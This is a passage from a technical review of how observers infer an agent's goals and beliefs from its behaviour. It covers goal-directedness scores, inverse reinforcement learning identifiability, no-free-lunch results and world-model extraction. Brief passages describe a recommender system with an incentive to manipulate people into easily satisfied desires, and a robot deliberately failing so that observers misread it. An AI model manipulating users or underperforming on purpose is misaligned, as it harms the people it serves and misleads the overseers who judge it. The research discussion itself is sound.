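so pᵢ is proportional to exp(βvᵢ), which is softmax. Raising u raises β. The free-energy theory reaches the same formula from a uniform default, but there β describes the agent's resources for searching. Here softmax expresses the observer's ignorance of how the agent decides, and the mouse's brain needn't do anything of the kind.

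In a problem with several decisions, where π is the counterpart's policy, π_β is the softmax policy for a utility function U, and n is the number of actions available at each decision, the score is

MEG(π) = max over β of E_π[Σ (log π_β(action) − log(1/n))].

The expectation is over what the counterpart actually does, and the sum is over its decisions. The score is zero if the counterpart acts at random or cannot affect U. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best β halves.

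With two actions, one of them always better, and logarithms to base 2, the best softmax policy simply matches the probability p that the counterpart takes the better action. The score is then

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A policy that always takes the better action scores 1 bit, one that takes it 90% of the time scores about 0.53, and one that takes it 70% of the time scores about 0.12. The score measures the average evidence per choice that the policy is not just flipping a fair coin. A hundred choices at 70% provide about 12 bits, or odds of roughly 3,700 to 1. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their mouse that goes for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 out of a maximum of 0.69.

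A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score could be made negative in such cases, but they keep it unsigned for simplicity. A mouse that always goes left scores zero with respect to cheese, although its behaviour is perfectly predictable.

The clock machine, which picks A for the first 42 seconds of each minute and B for the rest, is similarly predictable. If A is the better option, the machine scores 0.12 bits, the same as a coin that lands on A 70% of the time. Letting the observer see the clock doesn't raise the score, because a goal of getting A predicts A at every second. The machine would score a full bit only under a utility function that rewards A early in the minute and B late, but that function just restates the machine's rule as a goal. MacDermott and colleagues warn that any deterministic policy has maximal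 goal-directedness towards its own actions if the utility functions are flexible enough. They therefore recommend scoring a system on outcomes, such as where it ends up.

Orseau and colleagues' method handles the clock better because it compares the hypothesis that the system is an agent with the hypothesis that it is a device. Suppose the observer records 70 As and 30 Bs, and the possible goals are getting A and getting B. If the observer ignores the clock, both hypotheses give this record the same probability, so the posterior stays at one half. If the observer also notes whether each choice came in the first 42 seconds, the odds favor the device hypothesis by more than 10²⁴ to 1.

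### Finding the score

When the utility function is known, an algorithm can calculate MEG by adjusting β:

1. Start with any β and work backwards from the last decision to find the softmax policy. The value of an action includes a smoothed maximum of the values available afterwards, (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ), where Q is the value of each next action.
2. Compare the average utility of this policy with the counterpart's.
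3. If the counterpart does better, raise β. If it does worse, lower β. Then repeat.

Predictive accuracy has a single peak in β, so the procedure converges on the right score. When the utility function is unknown, the algorithm represents it with a neural network and adjusts the network's parameters along with β. This search can stop at a local maximum, so it gives only a lower bound on the score.

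MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row. Wind sometimes pushes it up an extra square. The agent gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for landing on a cliff square and loses 1 for any other square.

In one experiment, they scored ε-greedy policies. With respect to the true reward, the score fell from 2.4 at ε = 0.1 to 0.20 at ε = 0.5 and almost zero at ε = 0.7. When the algorithm was free to find its own utility function, the corresponding scores were 26.1, 2.9 and 0.1. (These are totals over many decisions, so they can't be compared with the mouse's.)

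In the other experiment, they scored optimal policies while making the goal wider.

| Width of the goal in squares | True reward | Best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A wider goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The true-reward score mostly falls as the goal widens, though it rises slightly at four squares. The other score stays high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy better than the true reward does. At a width of one, the search found a score of 34.3 although the true reward gives 37.8, so it evidently did not find the best utility function.

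An optimal policy scores 37.8, but the ε-greedy policy with ε = 0.1 scores only 2.4, which seems a large drop for occasional mistakes. The likely reason is that an ε-greedy agent steps off the cliff as readily as it makes a harmless detour, whereas a softmax agent that is good enough to reach the goal almost never falls off. The algorithm has to choose a low β to allow for the falls, which makes the model worse at predicting all the other moves. The score of 26.1 with a free utility function fits this explanation, since that function need not give falling off the cliff a very low utility. A low MEG score can therefore mean that the agent has a goal but makes mistakes that are improbable under the softmax model.

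### What a behavioural score misses

MEG can't distinguish an agent's ultimate goals from the means it uses to reach them. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a target only through some intermediate variables, it scores at least as high with respect to those variables as with respect to the target. An agent trying to bring something about next week will therefore also appear to pursue the intermediate effects it has tomorrow. This lets an observer detect goal-directed behaviour before the final outcome occurs.

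The score also depends on where the agent spends its time. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a single change in action at the start leads them to separate parts of the environment. The observer must be able to run other policies in the same environment, so a record of past behaviour isn't enough.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that the problem is more fundamental. They imagine a mouse looking for cheese where there is none. All its movements are equally good, so MEG is zero whether it is searching or wandering. They also ask whether the mouse's goal is a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or not being hungry. They conclude that a score can only show how well a formal model fits a system, and that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively.

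The missing cheese is a weak objection to MEG as a measure of evidence, because MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness doesn't show that a system lacks it. They also agree that the result depends on which variables the observer chooses. Rajcic and Søgaard have a stronger case when they add a second mouse. A mouse that sees the other move away from the cheese has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. A softmax model that includes only the cheese treats both as error. To recognise a bluff, the observer has to model what each mouse thinks the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable.

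An agent may also perform poorly because it is unable to do better. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that measures an agent's capabilities in controlled tasks, then compares its behaviour with the best it could do given those capabilities. This helps to distinguish an agent that can't do something from one that isn't trying, but the observer needs a suitable test for each capability.

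### Goals and beliefs without a noise model

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, look at a system's internal states as well as its behaviour. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent gets only clues about the state of the world. Biehl and Virgo consider a machine that updates its internal state after each input and produces an output that depends on the state. An observer can interpret the machine as solving a POMDP if there is a way to read each internal state as a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the hidden states of the world, such that:

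- whenever the machine receives an input, its new state represents the belief that Bayes' rule would produce from the old one;
- its output is always the best action given the belief that its state represents.

In their worked example, the machine's internal state is a number m between 0 and 1, which the observer interprets as the probability that a two-state world is in state 1. When m is 0 and the machine receives input 1, m moves to 0.25, as Bayes' rule requires given how the world changes and how reliable the inputs are.

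If a mouse walks away from the cheese, MEG counts the move as an error. But an observer who knew the mouse's internal states might find that they represent a false belief that the cheese is on the other side, in which case the mouse is acting sensibly.

This requires knowing how the machine works inside, which Biehl and Virgo admit is a strong assumption. The definition is also exact, so a machine that updates its beliefs slightly wrongly, or once takes the second-best action, no longer solves that POMDP. Some interpretations are too easy to find. For example, the clock machine can be interpreted as an agent that believes what the clock shows and wants to say A early in the minute and B late.

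In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) show how far this permissiveness goes. They take a system's complete policy, including what it would do after any sequence of inputs, and ask which combinations of goal and believed environment would make that policy optimal. The goal is always to make some success happen at least once, and the system can't see whether it already has. Every policy is optimal for at least one such combination, even if only a trivial one in which the system's actions make no difference.

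They then show that a policy is the only optimal one for some combination exactly when it is deterministic. A random policy is a mixture of deterministic policies, so if it is optimal, those policies are too, and it is never the only optimal one. For any deterministic policy, one can imagine an environment in which the first departure from it makes success permanently impossible. The system then follows the policy because it believes that any departure would make its goal impossible to achieve.

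McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for tests like that of Orseau and colleagues, because an agent could produce any deterministic behaviour. The theorem doesn't refute the gridworld results, but it shows that they depend heavily on the list of candidate goals and the prior over them, which behaviour alone can't justify. For example, the list didn't include running in circles, which might have been the goal of the triangle that did so.

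Their framework also shows how an observer can mistake good reasoning for error. Suppose only one success counts towards a system's goal. Its first action succeeds with probability 0.9, which takes it to environment X, and otherwise takes it to environment Y. The system can't tell which environment it is in. In X, action A would bring a second success, while in Y, action B would bring the first. The system should choose B, because it already has a success if it is in X. An observer who knows that X is nine times as likely as Y, but thinks the system's goal is to succeed from now on, would record B as a mistake every time.

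Memory limits can also make random choice part of a good decision procedure. In the absent-minded driver problem, the driver can't remember which exits they have already passed, and their best available policy involves choosing at random. Fitting an error rate to the driver's inconsistency would be misleading, because the inconsistency comes from following that policy.

Unlike Biehl and Virgo's method, this one doesn't require access to the system's internal states. But knowing a complete policy is a strong requirement, and the theory has no way to rank the many interpretations it allows. McGregor and colleagues suspect that bounded rationality may eventually help with this.

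### Looking inside a network

The internal states of a trained neural network are available, but nobody knows in advance what they mean. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to learn this from examples. They compare ways of generating a policy: picking one at random, picking a random reward function and finding a near-optimal policy for it, or doing the same with a sparse reward function, which gives reward in only a few situations and so tends to favour planning ahead. A policy's goal-directedness is the ratio of its probability under one of these methods to its probability under a less goal-directed one. A classifier can estimate this ratio. If it starts from even odds and assigns 90% probability to the more goal-directed method, the score is 9.

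Xu and Rivera first tried this in random environments with 10 states and 4 actions. Staying where it was was the best clue that a policy was random, and combining several clues improved accuracy by only about 1 to 4 percentage points. They then fine-tuned Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, training some versions on every token, or piece of text, in each solution and others on only one or ten random tokens. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations ranked the one-token, ten-token and every-token versions correctly, even on models fine-tuned on a different set of problems.

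This is a fact about training that a behavioural score isn't designed to detect. Xu and Rivera chose one-token training as an analogy to sparse reward, and their results don't show that a model trained on fewer tokens has more of a goal. They describe the evidence as preliminary. Rajcic and Søgaard object to the approach more generally because it relies on examples that someone has already labelled as goal-directed, and on the hope that the classifier will generalise from them.

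Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combine behavioural tests with a more direct look at what a model represents. They gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to walk to a goal square one step at a time. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When they added a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it closer to the key, though the share to expect by chance depends on where the key is. Counting these moves only as errors would treat them as noise, although the key apparently attracted the model.

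Behaviour alone couldn't show whether the model went wrong because it misread the map or because it planned badly. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained probes, small models that extract particular information from the activations. The probes recovered a rough map with approximate positions for the agent and the goal, as well as plans several steps long. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this internal map, so some moves that look wrong on the real grid may have been reasonable given the map the model had. The activations contained more information about the layout and later steps before the model reasoned in text, and more about the next move afterwards.

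To do this, the observer needs the model's activations and enough labelled examples to train a probe for each kind of information. This is easy on a grid but much harder when nobody knows what the goal might be. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information. To find out whether the model uses it, the observer would have to change the goal position encoded in the activations and see whether the agent walks somewhere else.

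## Recovering an agent's goals and beliefs from its choices

An observer who can't look inside an agent has to infer its goals from what it chooses. Economists have worked on this problem for decades under the name dynamic discrete choice, and computer scientists, mostly separately, under the name inverse reinforcement learning. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the two. Economists usually want to predict behaviour after a change. For example, Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for so long that nobody can tell from its records what would happen under a low tax, but economists can estimate this with a model of what car owners want. Computer scientists more often want a machine to do a task that nobody knows how to specify. In what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published application, researchers inferred travellers' route preferences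 from 110 million Google Maps trips and used them to improve route quality by 16–24%.

Economists and computer scientists both generally assume softmax choice, but for different reasons. Economists derive it from random utility with Gumbel errors, while computer scientists give the agent a bonus for the entropy of its policy, so it randomises on purpose. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two versions lead to the same equations, so nobody could distinguish them using only a record of states and actions.

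### What softmax choices reveal

A perfect optimiser's choices reveal little about its goals. If it always takes the same action in some state, the observer learns only that no other action is better, which would also be true if every reward were zero. A softmax agent's choices reveal more because the frequency of its errors shows how much better one action is than another.

When the agent makes a series of decisions, an action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for where it leads. Let R(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, and V(s) the value of being in state s. The discount factor γ, which is less than 1, reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay. A softmax agent then chooses a with probability

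π(a | s) = exp(β(R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s))),

where E averages over the possible next states s′. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

R(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The observer can estimate π by counting choices, but the counts contain no separate information about V. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that V could be any function. For each candidate function v, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy, and every reward function that produces that policy comes from some v.

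To see why any v works, build R from v and let V be the value function that an agent with this R really has. Write g for β(V − v). The equations then reduce to

exp(g(s)) = Σₐ π(a | s) exp(γE[g(s′)]).

In the state where g is lowest, the right-hand side is at least exp(γ min g), so min g ≥ γ min g. Since γ is less than 1, min g can't be negative. By the same argument in the state where g is highest, max g can't be positive. So g is zero everywhere, and V equals v.

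Counting gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward function consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state.

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely. Here the reward is identifiable only up to potential shaping, which means adding φ(s) − γE[φ(s′)] to the reward for any function φ of the state. For example, suppose that a woman moves between her kitchen and her study, and that γ is 0.9. These two reward functions differ by a φ of 10 in the study and 0 in the kitchen:

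| Action | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the kitchen | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the study | 0 | −9 |
| Stay in the study | 0 | 1 |
| Go to the kitchen | 0 | 10 |

With the first function she is indifferent, so she moves half the time. With the second, she loses 9 by entering the study and gains 10 by leaving at the next step, which is worth 9 when she enters. Waiting another step reduces the value of the 10 by 1, but she earns 1 for staying. So she is again indifferent and moves half the time.

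The difference may matter if the environment changes. Suppose that someone locks the study door while she is inside, and that the reward of 10 was for trying the door, whether or not it opens. At β = 1, the first function predicts that she will still try the door half the time. The second predicts that she will try it 99.99% of the time. (If the 10 was for arriving in the kitchen, she gets nothing for trying a locked door. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that when shaping depends on the state the agent actually reaches, it leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment.)

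An observer can remove the ambiguity with more information. Cao and colleagues show that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments, or sometimes under two different discount factors, identifies its reward up to a constant that doesn't affect behaviour. Watching the woman with the door unlocked and then locked would be enough. If the two environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. A known deadline can also help, because the agent's policy changes as time runs out while its reward function stays the same.

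Economists often use an anchor, an action whose reward they already know in every state. In the example, an observer who knows that staying put is worth nothing in either room can rule out the second reward function. Setting the anchor to zero for convenience would be riskier, since the woman might enjoy sitting in her study. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to select one reward function from all those that fit. This makes the answer unique, but it doesn't make the selected function more likely to be the agent's.

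Even these methods leave some ambiguity if the agent never encounters parts of the environment. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the identification result to continuous states and actions, and finds that the reward is also undetermined on events with zero probability under the agent's policy.

### Tea, coffee and the planner

All these results assume that the observer knows β. If β could be negative, the observer couldn't tell what the agent likes from what it dislikes, because reversing the sign of β and of every reward leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann drop the softmax assumption and ask what an observer can infer from an agent's complete policy when its planner could be anything.

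Suppose that a guest always takes tea when offered tea or coffee. At least three explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the drink with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Picks the drink with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Picks tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Tea |

The guest may be rational and like tea, be anti-rational and like coffee, or follow a fixed rule and want nothing. The planner in the last row would pick tea even if coffee were worth a thousand times more. Every policy has a planner like this, which ignores the reward function and returns that policy. This proves Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy.

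Further observation doesn't solve this problem, although it did for potential shaping. An anti-rational coffee lover acts exactly like a rational tea lover whatever is on the menu. More generally, reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function leaves the agent's behaviour the same in any environment.

This matters to anyone who wants to act on the guest's behalf. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, a host who serves the wrong drink can reduce the guest's reward by as much as 2. A host who chooses by tossing a coin limits the average loss to at most 1, and no strategy can guarantee a lower limit. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general result that any policy the observer adopts will, under some reward function, lose at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

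### Why simplicity doesn't help

No-free-lunch theorems like this one exist for many kinds of learning, and a preference for simple explanations usually makes them harmless in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that this preference doesn't rule out cases like the anti-rational coffee lover, even though that example seems contrived.

They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument is short:

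1. Any planner and reward function together produce the policy once the planner runs on the reward function. The instruction to do this is short, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy.
2. Given the policy, a few extra lines produce each of the degenerate explanations. One is a planner that ignores its input, with a reward of zero. Another is a reward function that pays 1 for whatever the policy does, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. The last reverses the sign of both.
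3. The degenerate explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

Reversing the signs in any explanation of an agent's choices, including the true one, gives an explanation of the same choices with the opposite goals, and it is only a few symbols longer. So we can't use a preference for simplicity to tell an agent's goals from their exact opposite.

The result depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single symbol and all the others are very long. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to languages in which the few operations they use are short to write, and most ordinary languages would qualify.

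They also conjecture that a reasonable account of a human being is much more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to explain, for instance, why a particular bias is stronger for chocolate than for wine, and settle what counts as a mistake, which people disagree about between cultures and change their own minds about. They argue for this conjecture but do not prove it, and the problem of reversed signs remains even if it is false.

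Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to work either. Penalising slow programs doesn't rule out a planner that ignores rewards, because it takes no longer to run than the policy. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, doesn't help because each degenerate explanation has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate explanations, but using one of them for half the situations and another for the rest could get around this.

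A better objection is that the shortest program for a policy may already contain a goal. The shortest description of a strong Go program's moves presumably includes the rules of Go and a search for winning positions. If we call this whole description a planner and pair it with a reward of zero, it still contains the search. An observer might therefore find the goal by reading the program, even though a reward of zero formally means that the agent wants nothing.

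Armstrong and Mindermann give an example that partly supports this. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which only four tens could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will. Her goals in the two cases are opposites, but her action is the same. If we could read her algorithm, we would see whether she estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when those chances are above or below one half.

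That works only if the variables in the algorithm mean what their names suggest, and the variables in a human brain have no names. Aronowitz, in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, argues that the difficulty goes further. Suppose someone slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles, but switches to the noodles when the menu also includes Lanzhou noodles, which she likes less than the Xi'an ones. In one model, she has stable preferences that she can consult only through noisy samples, and the comparison with the Lanzhou noodles gives her a clue about them. Another model uses the same mathematics but identifies her preferences with her dispositions to produce those samples, which makes the preferences themselves more complicated. The two models predict the same choices and the same sampling process. They differ in which part of that process counts as her preferences, so even a detailed procedural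 model might not determine an agent's goals.

### Errors that follow a pattern

An obvious compromise is to assume that people are rational apart from random error. This works well if their errors are random, but biases don't average out. Armstrong and Mindermann's example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a person's judgement. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of participants' social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods.

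Armstrong uses a simplified version to show why this is harder to deal with than noise. A student offers $25 for a cordless keyboard, plus a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of $5. But if the student first thinks about the last two digits of their social security number, s, the offer becomes

¾ × $25 + ¼ × s + random error.

A student whose number ends in 10 then offers about $21 on average, and one whose number ends in 90 offers about $41. The average over all students is about $31.

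A model in which everyone values the keyboard at $25 and makes random errors can't account for this. With a hundred students, it predicts an average offer within about a dollar of $25. Adding more noise to the model would make the observed average less surprising, but it wouldn't explain why students with higher numbers offer more.

Two explanations fit the data equally well. In one, the students value the keyboard at $25, and their planner moves each offer a quarter of the way towards s, the number they have just thought about. In the other, a student's real valuation is $18.75 + s/4, and the planner only adds random error. The two explanations assign the same probability to any given offer, and they are about equally complex because both include the same formula. More data would rule out the simple noise model more firmly but would never favour one of these explanations over the other.

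Nearly everyone would prefer the explanation with the bias, because a keyboard is no more useful to someone whose number ends in 90. That reason comes from a belief about what people could sensibly want, not from the offers. An observer could try to replace this belief with a general rule, such as preferring simple reward functions and allowing complicated planners. The rule gives the right answer for the keyboard, but it would also classify someone's elaborate taste in music as a bias.

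### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call beliefs of this kind normative assumptions. These assumptions concern which goals are likely or what counts as approximately rational, and we can't learn them from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from facts about what is.

People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't refute the theorems, because people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity. I find this convincing, but agreement doesn't show that the shared assumptions are correct.

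The observer could also guess the planner in a principled way by treating apparent biases as sensible uses of limited resources in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this would be extremely hard in practice, and that it assumes people have roughly the same goals as evolution, which they clearly don't.

Softmax with a positive β is itself quite a strong normative assumption. It rules out the anti-rational coffee lover and allows the identification theorems to work, but it would lead researchers to misinterpret the keyboard offers. Researchers can look for weaker assumptions, and experiments on biased agents test some of them. Asking people what they want also seems possible, but someone still has to decide when to believe the answers, because people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

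The choice of assumption matters especially when the observer can influence the agent. Suppose a recommendation system shows someone a manipulative advertisement and they buy the product. The system could conclude that they really like the product, or that the advertisement made them act against their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system trying to satisfy inferred preferences may have an incentive to manipulate people even if it considers the first explanation unlikely. It can induce whatever desire would be easiest to satisfy, and the potential gain may be large enough to make up for the low probability that this desire is a real preference.

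### Known goals, unknown beliefs

An observer who knows an agent's goal and is certain that it is rational still can't always predict what it will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an AI system will do outside the environment where an observer has watched it. They assume that the AI always takes the action it believes is best for a known goal, and that it is grounded, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each of its decisions in the observed environment.

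In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. The patient's blood pressure and recovery may both depend on characteristics that nobody measures. The observer knows the following frequencies for each treatment:

| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Good blood pressure, recovers | 20% | 40% |
| Good blood pressure, doesn't recover | 20% | 0% |
| Poor blood pressure, recovers | 20% | 20% |
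| Poor blood pressure, doesn't recover | 40% | 40% |

Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so the AI chooses treatment 1. Suppose all patients start taking a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that both reproduce the table exactly. In one, treatment 1 would now work for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 would work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. The AI could believe either, so the observer can't tell which treatment it would choose.

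The observer can still work out limits on how well each treatment works. The 40% of patients who would have had good blood pressure anyway should respond as before. The table doesn't show how the other 60% would respond with the second drug. Treatment 1 could therefore work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of patients, and treatment 0 for anywhere from 20% to 80%. In the AI's model, the advantage of treatment 1 must lie between −40 and +80 percentage points.

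Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can rule out a decision exactly when its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some alternative. Ruling out a decision is easier when the new condition was already common. If 90% of patients already had good blood pressure, and among them treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time, then under the new drug treatment 1 would work for at least 90% of all patients and treatment 0 for at most 55%. The observer could be sure that a grounded AI would choose treatment 1.

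A softmax model with the correct goal but the wrong causal model could treat the AI's sensible choices as noise, just as it could with the choices of the mouse that had a false belief about the cheese. Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone can't show whether an AI believes its decisions are fair or harmful.

### Extracting a world model

An observer who can give the agent new goals can infer more from its choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) restates and extends an earlier theorem that shows how to recover the probabilities in an environment from an agent's choices. The theorem requires the agent to be good at a wide range of goals, including long ones, and to be able to get from any state of the environment to any other.

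Suppose that a robot lives in a building with a sticky door that opens on 70% of attempts. The observer doesn't know this figure but can ask the robot to achieve either of two goals:

- press button A, then try the door 100 times and have it open at most k times;
- press button B, then try the door 100 times and have it open more than k times.

The robot has to commit with its first action. When k is 50 it should press B, and when k is 90 it should press A. The observer repeats the question for every k and looks for where the robot switches from B to A. For a perfect robot, this happens when k is about 70, so the observer estimates the probability at 70%. By asking similar questions about other states and actions, the observer can reconstruct the whole environment.

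The robot needn't be perfect. Let δ be the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. For a deterministic agent that can handle goals of n steps, the error in an estimated probability p is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Cifuentes extends the result to agents that choose at random, but the bound is looser and δ must be less than one half. For p = 0.7, δ = 0.2 and goals of 201 steps, the maximum error is about 0.05 for a deterministic agent and 0.08 for a randomised one. If δ is 0.4, these rise to about 0.06 and 0.11.

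A coin toss shows why one half is the limit. An agent that presses A or B at random and then does its best succeeds half the time, whatever k is. The better option can't succeed more than 100% of the time, so the agent always achieves at least half the best possible success rate. But its first action reveals nothing about the door. A deterministic agent can't split its choice between A and B like this. In practice, an observer would also have to ask a randomised agent each question many times to find out which button it favours.

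Cifuentes also covers agents that see only part of their environment, and shows that competence at a smaller set of goals is enough for extraction. For a randomised agent with a fixed δ below one half, the error still goes to zero as n grows, so a capable agent needs knowledge of its environment even if it randomises.

This is consistent with the medical example, because the robot's answers show how the building responds to the robot's own actions, whereas the second drug was someone else's intervention on a variable with hidden causes. The observer also has to assume that the robot pursues the goals it is given. A robot that tried to fail would press the opposite button every time, and an observer who didn't know this would misinterpret its answers.

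### Response times

Observers can often record how long a choice took as well as what it was. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) show that response times can reveal preferences without any assumption about the shape of the noise distribution. Avoiding such assumptions would remove a source of error in economics. In one case they cite, the same data favoured different theories of choice under risk depending on whether the researchers allowed the amount of noise to vary.

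Someone can choose x over y in 70% of trials even if they value y more on average. Suppose that y is really better by 1 unit, and that noise with a mean of zero adds 3 units to the difference in favour of x in 70% of trials and subtracts 7 in the other 30%. The person then sees x as better by 2 units in 70% of trials and y as better by 8 units in the rest. Softmax would wrongly imply from these choices that they prefer x.

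Response times can expose this. People generally decide faster when two options differ more, and psychologists find this even when people are asked which of two numbers is greater. The person in the example should therefore choose y quickly and x slowly. If they take longer over y, the noise can't have this lopsided shape.

Let p be the probability of choosing x, and let F(x)(t) and F(y)(t) be the shares of x choices and y choices that take no longer than t. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that x is at least as good as y if

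F(y)(t) ≤ (p / (1 − p)) F(x)(t) for every t.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p makes the condition easier to understand. For any time limit, the person must have chosen x at least as often as y within that limit. If they chose y ten times and x eight times within the first second, the condition fails, even if they chose x far more often overall.

This is because fast choices correspond to large differences in momentary value. If the condition holds, then for every size d, a difference of at least d in favour of x is at least as likely as one in favour of y. The average difference therefore can't favour y. Since the noise averages zero, this average is the true difference in value.

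The theorem applies to choices between two options. It requires response time to fall as the momentary difference in value grows, in the same way whichever option is ahead, but the observer needn't know the exact relationship. Response times can also include extra noise from an independent source. The condition always holds for data from random utility models with symmetric noise that satisfy these timing assumptions. It also holds for data from standard drift-diffusion models, in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold. An observer who assumes softmax can therefore use the test without losing any correct conclusions.

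If the observer assumes the noise is symmetric, response times can also predict choices between options the person has never compared. Suppose the person chooses z over x 80% of the time and z over y 60% of the time. Softmax with a single β would imply that y is better than x, because the person chooses y over z more often than x over z. But the comparison between z and y might just be noisier.

To find out, the observer looks at the fastest quarter of the choices of z over x, which make up 20% of the trials with that pair. With symmetric noise, the momentary difference exceeds twice the true difference as often as it falls below zero, which is 20% of the time. The slowest choice in this group therefore corresponds to twice the true difference between z and x. For y, the observer uses the fastest two-thirds of the choices of z, by the same reasoning. If the cut-off time is 2 seconds for x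 and 1 second for y, then z is closer in value to x than to y, and the person should choose x over y more than half the time. If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, the observer can calculate the exact probability.

The timing assumption is still an assumption about the decision procedure, and some agents don't satisfy it. The rejection sampler, which draws options from its default distribution until it accepts one, has the same distribution of response times whichever option it chooses. Suppose that it values y 0.1 units more than x but draws x four times as often. At β = 1, it chooses x over y by odds of about 3.6 to 1, so it passes the test for preferring x even though it values y more.

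## Agents whose errors are systematic

Someone who smokes every day but wishes they could quit makes the same mistake thousands of times. An observer who assumes the smoker's choices follow a softmax model with positive β will infer a strong preference for smoking. Measuring how often such inferences are wrong is hard because nobody has an independent record of what real people want. Researchers have therefore mostly studied simulated agents whose goals and biases they chose, or people pursuing goals they were given.

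### Temptation and foresight

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, build a procedural model of people who have false beliefs and who abandon their plans. They model abandoned plans with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value and k measures impatience.

With k = 1 and steps of one day, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the delayed $110 is worth only $55 to them now. If both payments are moved back 30 days, the $110 is worth $3.44 and the $100 is worth $3.23, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. On the thirtieth day they change their mind and take the $100. Someone with a constant discount factor γ never does this, because a further 30 days' delay multiplies the value of both payments by γ³⁰.

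People may or may not see such reversals coming. A naive agent expects its future self to weigh things as it does now, while a sophisticated agent predicts its future choices correctly. In the model, the value of taking action a in state s, seen from d steps earlier, is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)],

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Both types of agent act by softmax on this value with d = 0. When planning, however, the naive agent assumes that it will choose a′ using the values at delay d + 1. The sophisticated agent knows that by then the delay will be zero.

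The paper's main example is a town with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut chain. Suppose k = 1, a doughnut is worth 10, and a meal at the café is worth 24.

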